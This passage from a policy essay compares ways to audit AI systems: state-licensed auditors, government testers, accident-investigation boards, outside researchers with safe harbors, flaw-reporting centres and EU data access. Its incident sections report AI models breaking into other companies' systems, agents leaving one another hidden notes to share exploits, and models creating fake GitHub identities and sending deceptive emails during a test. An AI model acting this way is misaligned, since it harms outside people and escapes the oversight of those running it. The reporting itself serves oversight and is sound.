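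California has instead started with the auditors. Fathom sponsored SB 813, and the version before the Assembly committee in July was close to the regulatory-markets idea. A new seven-member commission would have written a minimum standard based on state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the minimum. IVOs would have assessed systems against the advanced standard. The Alliance for Secure AI liked this division of labour because a standing commission could update standards that would become outdated if written into a statute.

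The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. An adequate test for a medical chatbot has little in common with one for a credit-scoring system. The trade association TechNet worried that states would adopt conflicting definitions, since Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme. Both objections had some merit.

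The bill no longer included the commission or the two standards when Governor Newsom signed it in September. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. By 2028 the agency must decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what qualifications they need, and when to suspend or remove them. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods.

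California has therefore kept the licensing part of Clark and Hadfield's scheme but dropped most of the other part, in which the government sets the outcome it wants. The agency will judge whether an auditor is competent, but apart from existing state law there will be no official standard for how safe an AI system should be. This makes the law easier for companies to accept, but it also lets two IVOs use incompatible tests while both carry the state's designation.

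The California law is broader than the federal bill in one respect, because its IVOs can assess any AI system and any kind of risk. Another California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Tarn could hire an IVO to check whether its procedures met that law, but it wouldn't have to.

New York's A11636 is still a bill. The state already has a frontier AI law modelled partly on California's SB 53, a 2025 act that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

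In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes a system in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government gains ways to check their claims. The report advises California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also warns that early choices will shape the system for years. One of these choices is how detailed a safety framework must be, and a vaguer framework gives a compliance audit less to check.

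### Notified bodies in Europe

The European Union has used private assessors called notified bodies for decades. A national authority designates and monitors these bodies, which check certain products before the manufacturer can sell them. In most cases the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies sparingly. Companies may assess most high-risk AI systems themselves, including those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. The Act requires notified bodies mainly for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, and for AI in products like medical devices that already require outside certification. Notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose models.

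The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due in 2026 and 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Where the law does require a notified body, a company can't lawfully put its product on the European market if that body refuses a certificate. American IVOs would lack this power. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could receive a damning assessment and keep its model on sale unless the Secretary of Commerce intervened. The European approach suits products that change slowly. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot updated every few weeks, because the certificate would soon describe an old version unless the notified body approved each change.

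### Whether enough auditors exist

All these plans depend on people who can do the audits. When California was considering AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but others without that interest have reached similar conclusions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's own blueprint for federal rules, including third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist.

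The California committee drew a different lesson from the trade groups' letter. Legislators had repeatedly put compulsory audits into AI bills and then removed them. Earlier versions of SB 53 and of SB 243, the chatbot law, required independent audits, but neither final law does. In the committee's view, the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who could conduct an audit, to what standards, and how to keep auditors independent and accountable. On that view, the shortage of auditors is a reason to start licensing them. Firms won't train many auditors before they have customers, and lawmakers are reluctant to require audits before there are auditors. A licensing system that starts in a few years gives firms some reason to invest.

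The number of auditors needed also depends on the law. If eight companies qualified as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act, they would need eight compliance audits and at least 16 adequacy assessments a year. A few well-staffed IVOs could probably manage the assessments, especially since the bill lets them subcontract specialised parts if they remain responsible for the whole. The trade groups' objection is much stronger against a law requiring an audit of every AI system used in hiring, lending and medicine, which would need a whole profession of auditors.

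When demand for assessors exceeds supply, regulators have to choose between delaying the rules and keeping useful products from the people who need them. The EU faced this choice after it tightened its rules for medical devices, because there were too few notified bodies (the organizations that assess devices) to recertify the devices already on sale. In Regulation 2023/607, the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, partly to prevent shortages in hospitals.

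The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by tying the adequacy assessments to the supply of IVOs. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with available capacity. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed an IVO the day they were finished, developers would have until about 18 months after the bill's passage to hire one. The first six-monthly report might then arrive two years after passage. But the yearly compliance audit would become compulsory after one year whether or not enough auditors were available.

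Even if a few IVOs could handle the work, they would make a poor market. With only three, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence because the other two would have to take on the clients. Accounting has had this problem since 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed over its audits of Enron and left four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so Congress would at least find out early if competition wasn't developing.

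The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the whole industry, so the close ties between evaluators and AI companies reduce the supply further. One writer of Carnegie's report has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Recruiting more auditors won't supply the missing methods. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable protection against catastrophe. Read literally, that is more than any current evaluator could promise. The Under Secretary could apply the standard leniently and license firms anyway, and their reports would have to describe any limits on what they could assess. But if the Under Secretary applied it strictly, there might be no licensed firms, and the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

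## The case for government inspection

Under licensing, an AI company still chooses and pays its auditor. Supporters of government inspection want the state to examine the companies directly, as it does airliners and nuclear plants.

The best argument for government inspection is that inspectors can legally compel access to evidence. If Tarn, the invented chatbot company, withheld its conversation logs, a hired auditor could do little more than complain in the report. An inspector with legal powers could demand the logs, question the employees who review flagged conversations, and seek a fine if Tarn refused. Governments have begun to use such powers on chatbot companies. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

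Governments also have information that private firms don't. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps most would-be attackers fail at, and governments keep some of that secret. A government inspector doesn't risk losing a client by reporting bad news. Voters can also remove the politicians responsible for a lax inspector, but have no say over an auditing firm.

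### How other industries divide the work

Other industries have already had to choose between public and private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine of their audit regimes. They began with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, favoured those with fast innovation as measured by patents, and studied a typical product or security system. Eight of the regimes are American: civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

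The researchers scored seven conditions in each case as low, medium or high. Four describe the industry: how uncertain its risks are, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how much the public cares, and how concentrated the market is. The other three describe the audit: how hard it is to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how rare the necessary skills are. Some measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the scores were high.

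From this pattern the researchers derived a three-step method for choosing an auditor, which the cybersecurity of nuclear plants illustrates well.

1. **Decide whether the audit is critical.** An attack on a plant could be catastrophic, and a description of its defences would help a saboteur. The risks are only moderately uncertain and the claims only moderately hard to verify, but the possible harm and the secrecy make the audit critical. The auditor must therefore be a public body or an expert whom the public body appoints.
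2. **Decide who can do the work efficiently.** A few companies run the plants, so the number of audits is manageable even for a slow-moving agency. The skills are specialised but not extremely rare, and strong public concern makes it easier for the agency to get money and staff.
3. **Match the auditor to the task.** The public body judges the evidence and collects it with help from the plant's own staff. Private parties can help write the audit rules, but the state keeps the final judgement.

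The case for government inspection is weaker for radio devices. Private bodies do most of the testing because there are too many devices for officials to test each one, the potential harm is fairly low, and the tests reveal few secrets.

A longer version of the study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), gives the scores and estimates how many auditing staff the public bodies employ. It then scales those numbers to the US generative AI industry, which was worth an estimated $25 billion in 2024.

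| Regime | Average score (1 = low, 3 = high) | Public auditing staff | Staff if scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounting | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | – | Hundreds, if the risks prove critical |

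The researchers acknowledge that the staff estimates are rough. The accounting figure evidently leaves out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which employs hundreds of people.

Stein and colleagues recommend dividing audits of advanced AI between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take part directly in tests for critical risks when those tests require sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. They might need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. Private firms could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks. The government would accredit these firms and punish poor work.

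The study describes who audits what but doesn't measure the results, so it can't show that this division would work well. Aviation scores near the top for government involvement, yet the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people. The score for AI also covers almost the whole range, from a little above securities to above nuclear plants. A reader who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can accept the whole method and still prefer private auditors. But under the first step, companies may choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised, and that isn't yet true of frontier models.

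The researchers left out audits of finished products such as Tarn's chatbot, for which their method would probably give a mixed answer. Tests for harm to suicidal users are far from standard and the logs are extremely private, which favours a public auditor, but there are far too many chatbots for inspectors to examine them all. The state could inspect the logs of the largest services and leave private auditors to check the written procedures of the rest.

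### What government testers do now

The main US testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the Trump administration renamed it. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the center's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in updated form.

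By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet available to the public. Few private evaluators could match its testing arrangements. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, so the testers can measure what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

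The centre's budget is much less impressive. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $200,000 per employee, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers.

A separate voluntary framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order calls for a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to fall under the framework. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before giving early access to "other trusted partners". The order rules out compulsory licensing or approval.

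AI companies reviewed the resulting framework at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that under the framework, companies should submit models when they are nearly ready for launch. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what users will get, but it leaves less time to fix the problems testers find. Nolan's sources also said the framework appears to omit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would exempt the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

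| Body | Power to demand a model | Money | Staff | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None; tests by agreement | $10 million a year | Small team under an acting director | Some evaluations, until it stopped in 2026 |
| White House framework | None; developers volunteer | The order sets aside none | Officials from several agencies | Neither its rules nor its benchmark |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers set it up without any; tests by agreement | About $80 million a year, on ABC News' comparison | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Research, testing software and some results |

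None of the three can compel developers to cooperate, which is the power that makes government inspection attractive. The European Commission comes closer. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints, and require access to source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The Act thus gives Europe legal powers for the kind of inspection that Stein and colleagues recommend, but using them requires an office with enough staff.

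American companies may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that on 12 June the US government barred non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that this effectively took the models off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security. A developer that declines a voluntary test must now consider what else the government might do. Officials get much of the access a law would give them, without the limits it would set on how they use that access.

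### Rules that the public cannot read

The White House has no plans to publish the August framework. It hasn't told the public which models qualify, what thresholds apply or who the trusted partners are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also complained that the administration was building a licensing regime in secret.

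There are good reasons to keep test questions and the details of successful attacks secret, but they don't apply to the rules about which companies take part, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result. Britain's institute has published a good deal about its tests without explaining how to carry out attacks.

CAISSI also published evaluations, including one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, but then stopped. Congress began asking why in August. Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. In October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks, in partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other testers can use the benchmark, but it doesn't show the public how the government's own tests turned out.

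This secrecy weakens the argument from democracy. Voters can't judge an inspector whose rules and findings they never see. They would learn more from a private auditor that had to publish a summary than from an inspector with full access that published nothing.

ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where the US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, measures what happens to the dummies inside and publishes the results.

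### How accident investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows that a government body can compel evidence and publish its findings. The board investigates aircraft accidents and some serious accidents on railways, roads and water. Its investigators can enter accident sites, inspect records and subpoena witnesses. They look for causes and safety lessons, and don't decide who should pay or go to prison.

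The airline, the manufacturer and the unions can lend engineers to an investigation, since they know the aircraft best, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. The board controls the inquiry, writes the conclusions, and then publishes a report on the probable cause, with recommendations.

US law prevents anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit over the accident. If the board concludes that a faulty valve caused a crash, a victim's family can't show the jury that conclusion. The family can generally still use the investigators' separate factual reports, and its lawyers can seek the maintenance records through discovery and hire their own expert to testify about the valve. The rule gives companies and witnesses less reason to fight over the wording of the conclusions, but it also makes the family pay to prove again what the government has already worked out.

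The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) describes the board urging lawmakers in July 2026 to reconcile their competing bills. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that by November Congress had agreed to require equipment in civilian aircraft that helps pilots locate nearby traffic, but was still arguing about the military. The bill addresses 50 of the board's recommendations. Almost 22 months after the crash, publicity had kept the recommendations under discussion, but they still weren't law.

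### An accident board for AI

An AI version would have had much to investigate in 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, much of the public account came from OpenAI. Nolan describes a conference talk by two OpenAI researchers, who said that AI agents had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository and later used it to share partial exploits and divide up the work. METR also investigated, but it had no power to compel OpenAI to hand over anything.

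Soon afterwards, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. The testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, and said this was the same type of mistake Anthropic had disclosed a week before. A company investigating its own accident could easily miss such a pattern, whereas a board with access to all the companies could warn everyone else who used similar test environments.

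The closest current proposal is a bipartisan bill to create a review board for cybersecurity and AI, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Two other House bills would require companies to report incidents. A Republican bill from June would require developers to tell the federal government about serious safety failures and security breaches (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Reporting alone would give officials the company's version of events, which someone would still have to check.

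The United States has tried a similar board before. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration modelled partly on the NTSB, had no subpoena power. It still produced a severe report in 2024 on a breach at Microsoft, which had cooperated. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. This suggests that a new board needs a basis in statute at least as much as subpoena power.

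Everyday harms would be harder for such a board to investigate because, unlike plane crashes, they can go unnoticed. A coroner may never learn that someone who died by suicide had spent months talking to a chatbot. Aircraft carry recorders that survive a crash, but AI companies could delete the relevant logs, so the board would need rules to prevent that. It could investigate only a few deaths, but if it chose them well, it could still show how a long conversation had weakened Tarn's safeguards, and other companies could check for the same problem.

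### Pay, expertise and political pressure

Governments pay less than AI companies, and critics of government inspection say the state therefore can't attract people who understand frontier models. Governments can narrow the gap, however. Britain's institute has advertised research posts at salaries well above normal civil-service rates. A US inspectorate with 300 employees at an average cost of $300,000 would spend $90 million a year, nine times CAISI's budget but only slightly more than Britain already spends. Some experts would accept less than a company offers because they want to do public work. For rare skills, the government could appoint outside specialists for a single inspection, as Stein and colleagues suggest.

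Even well-funded testers make mistakes. In July 2026 Britain's institute gave models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards for cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, Nolan reports. They created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute disclosed the incident and began building better network controls and monitoring. The episode shows that a government needs its own people who understand how these tests go wrong, and that giving an inspector a powerful model creates risks. It doesn't show that private testers are safer, since they have made similar errors.

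Political pressure is the hardest objection to answer, and the American record supports it. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job of CAISI director after four days. The next director resigned within months. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In that report, critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money.

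The industry has influence over the White House too. Trump had planned to sign the testing order in May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from the former White House adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30. According to PBS, Trump had told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A government that wants its companies to win a race also has a conflict of interest, even though it doesn't depend on their fees.

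A better legal design would help. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". According to Cybersecurity Dive, the bill would give the testing centre a basis in law. Congress could also give the centre's leaders fixed terms, as it did for members of the NTSB, although Trump dismissed one of those members in 2025 before the term ended. A duty to publish may be harder to evade. When CAISI stopped publishing, lawmakers could only ask why. If the law required a public summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days, with dangerous details removed, anyone could identify a missing summary as a breach.

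## The case for outside researchers and public-information bodies

Academics, journalists and campaign groups that have no contract with an AI company can choose their own questions and publish the answers without the company's permission. Inspectors, by contrast, examine what the law or a minister requires, and hired auditors examine what their contract covers.

The choice of questions matters because whoever commissions an audit usually asks about their own risks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of police software. Its makers naturally focus on the police, who are their customers, but its mistakes affect people in the neighbourhoods the police patrol.

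Outsiders can also test a system without warning the company. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. A researcher who opens an ordinary account with Tarn, the invented chatbot company, gets the same chatbot as everyone else, whereas a hired auditor has to make sure that Tarn hasn't supplied a better one.

Official testers can miss a problem for years because nobody told them to look for it. The US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition regularly but didn't measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. It then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely identified. Raji and colleagues credit an outside audit, *Gender Shades*, with prompting NIST to look.

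### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Most existing test collections contained mainly lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by gender and skin type and compared the products' error rates across the groups.

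Each product was wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden most of this difference.

In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again for a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
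|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had error rates close to those it had reported for the other three. This is good evidence that naming a company can make it fix a problem, and that its competitors may not fix the same problem in their own products.

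However, the comparison was not an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so their products may also have been improving. The named companies knew what kind of test they had failed and could have tuned their products to pass it. IBM's product still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six.

A better score also does not settle whether anyone should use the product. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The claim did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected images of people's faces.

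### Institutions for outsiders

Raji and colleagues think that outsiders have achieved a lot with very little support, and that most audit proposals ignore them. They compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health, transport and environmental protection. They conclude that if a company chooses and pays its auditor, sets the scope, controls access and faces few consequences, the audit may be no different in practice from the company auditing itself.

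They propose five changes:

- **Incident reporting.** A national system would collect complaints about algorithms, and regulators would use them to decide which products need an audit. Regulators could also pay outsiders to investigate products that attract repeated complaints.
- **An oversight board.** It would set rules on independence, vet auditors and discipline those who broke the rules.
- **Accreditation.** Journalists, law firms and public-interest groups could qualify as well as academics, whose interest in novel results may not match what affected people need to know. The researchers prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners and studies of accountants and dentists found little improvement in quality.
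- **Mediated access.** Auditors would test a system without receiving a copy of it. NIST already does this with facial recognition by having companies run their models through a special interface.
- **A registry.** Every audit would produce a report, and a database would hold at least a summary of it, so a company couldn't bury a bad result under a non-disclosure agreement.

The oversight board is the proposal most likely to cause trouble for outsiders. An accredited journalist could see more than an unaccredited one but could also lose that access. The board could reasonably withdraw access from someone who leaked users' private messages. If it could also stop people from testing a public chatbot and publishing the results, outsiders would be worse off than they are now.

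The evidence behind these proposals is uneven. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that they drew it selectively from many fields and focused mainly on the United States. They also examined each feature separately, although access may help only when the auditor is independent.

### Bans and legal threats

Social media companies have shown how a firm can obstruct outside research. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. The German group AlgorithmWatch reported legal threats from Instagram. The ACLU gained access to study discrimination in Facebook's advertising only through a legal settlement.

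AI companies have even more control, because most chatbots require an account and users can't see one another's conversations. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account or sue. In the United States, it could invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or a copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

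Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Other researchers said they chose safer topics or shared their findings only with friends. These reports came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such research, so they can't show how many others gave up before starting.

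AI companies still ban some users by mistake. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who had been using its tools to study the software in a Samsung television. OpenAI cited "cyber abuse", and the researcher lost about $500 in credit. Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account and apologised, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). An OpenAI employee said that such blocks were mostly accidents because the boundary was hard to draw. That is probably true, but a graduate student might have waited longer than this researcher, who was well known and whose ban had caused a public row.

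Researchers can avoid bans by switching to models they can download and run themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the early testing focused on Meta's Llama models, partly for this reason. By July 2026, some security specialists were leaving restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). If testers do the same, the most widely used products could get less outside scrutiny than products with far fewer users.

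### A safe harbor for researchers

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who research its systems in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and reinstate those wrongly suspended.

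Suppose a researcher poses as a suicidal teenager to test Tarn's chatbot, and Tarn's software flags and suspends the account. The researcher appeals, shows the research plan, and gets the account back. To qualify, the researcher must have avoided other users' data, reported any serious flaw promptly, and kept dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Tarn couldn't refuse the research on the grounds that the results might embarrass it.

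Who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith is critical. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher who had found something damaging would have depended on the judgement of the company it damaged. Longpre and colleagues want independent reviewers involved, and suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance.

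Even a generous promise from a company can't protect researchers from criminal prosecution. This matters when they test whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material, because producing such an image can be a crime whatever the motive. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance or pass laws for these cases.

Few companies have made either promise in full. OpenAI widened its legal protection to cover "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but the scope remained ambiguous. Of the seven developers, only Cohere fully met the researchers' criterion for a legal safe harbor, and it disclosed no process for appealing a suspension. None offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a summary of the findings from early 2025.

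In January 2026, the bug-reporting company HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no company that had done so. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI selected and commissioned its own network of testers. Anthropic told researchers not to disclose a vulnerability without notice from the company, and said it wanted only to coordinate the timing.

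The standard text, HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, covers safety flaws and unintended results as well as security holes. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith researchers and exempts them from any terms of service that would restrict their research. But the promise covers only research reported to the company while the programme is active. The text also doesn't mention restoring suspended accounts or provide for an outsider to settle disputes about good faith. It therefore provides most of the legal safe harbor but little of the technical one.

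### A shared system for reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw safely still has to decide whom to tell. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a common reporting system. Such a system is needed because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats others too. Telling only one developer leaves the others exposed, and posting the trick on social media also informs attackers.

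Suppose a researcher finds that Tarn's chatbot fails to offer a crisis line in 42 of 100 long conversations. The researcher would fill in a standard report with the version tested, the time, the steps to reproduce the failure, and the policy it violates. The report would also state how often the failure occurred, since a single screenshot could be a fluke.

The report would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. If Tarn had built its chatbot on another developer's model, the center would alert that developer and other companies that used the model. It would set a deadline for repairs and then make the flaw public. Tarn could ask for more time but couldn't keep the finding secret indefinitely, as it could if the finding were reported only by private email.

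Under the proposal, companies would also pay rewards for a wider range of flaws. Many existing programmes pay only for security problems, such as a way to steal passwords, so someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice gets nothing.

In April 2025, Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* described plans for a prototype website and talks with partners about a pilot of the center. The closest industry plan came in August 2026 from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 companies and other organisations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the alliance's proposed exchange would give members four business days to report an AI security incident and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. Nvidia and Hugging Face helped draft the plan, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance. The exchange is narrower than the researchers' proposal because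 it would collect only security incidents from member companies. Tarn's missing crisis line is not a security incident, so the exchange would not cover it.

### How a data-access intermediary works

Safe harbors and flaw reports help people who test a product from outside, but researchers need the company's data to learn how the product has treated its actual users. A data-access intermediary between the company and the researcher keeps the company from choosing who sees the data and limits what the researcher can do with it.

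Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives national regulators this role for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. (The same law requires yearly audits of these companies.) A researcher studying whether a video app steers teenagers towards self-harm would go through four steps.

1. **Vetting.** The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The application must show a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, the source of funding, and the ability to keep the data secure. It must also explain why the study needs these data to understand a systemic risk in the EU.
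2. **Request.** The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the application, normally within 80 working days. It then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and may do so only because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.
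3. **Secure access.** The request specifies how the researcher will receive the data. Sensitive records might stay in a protected computing environment, where the researcher can analyse them but can't take copies away.
4. **Publication.** The researcher must make the results available to the public free of charge, without exposing personal data.

In 2022, the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, proposed a more specialised body. This independent intermediary would review research proposals and check whether platforms' data and documentation were good enough to use.

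Experience with Facebook shows why the second job matters. Researchers who worked with the company received incomplete data late and without a clear guide to what the variables meant. One told a reporter it was "the most frustrating thing I've been involved in". In 2021 Facebook admitted that one dataset had left out about half of its American users. A regulator that only approves applications might miss such a gap, and a researcher who had never seen the full data would struggle to detect it. The law allows coordinators to consult independent experts but doesn't set up the body that the Observatory wanted.

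Researchers could apply for non-public data only from 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. An application filed that day might not have reached the platform until late February 2026, so few studies can have gone from application to publication by December 2026. A separate right to data that are already public has existed for longer, but platforms have resisted it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

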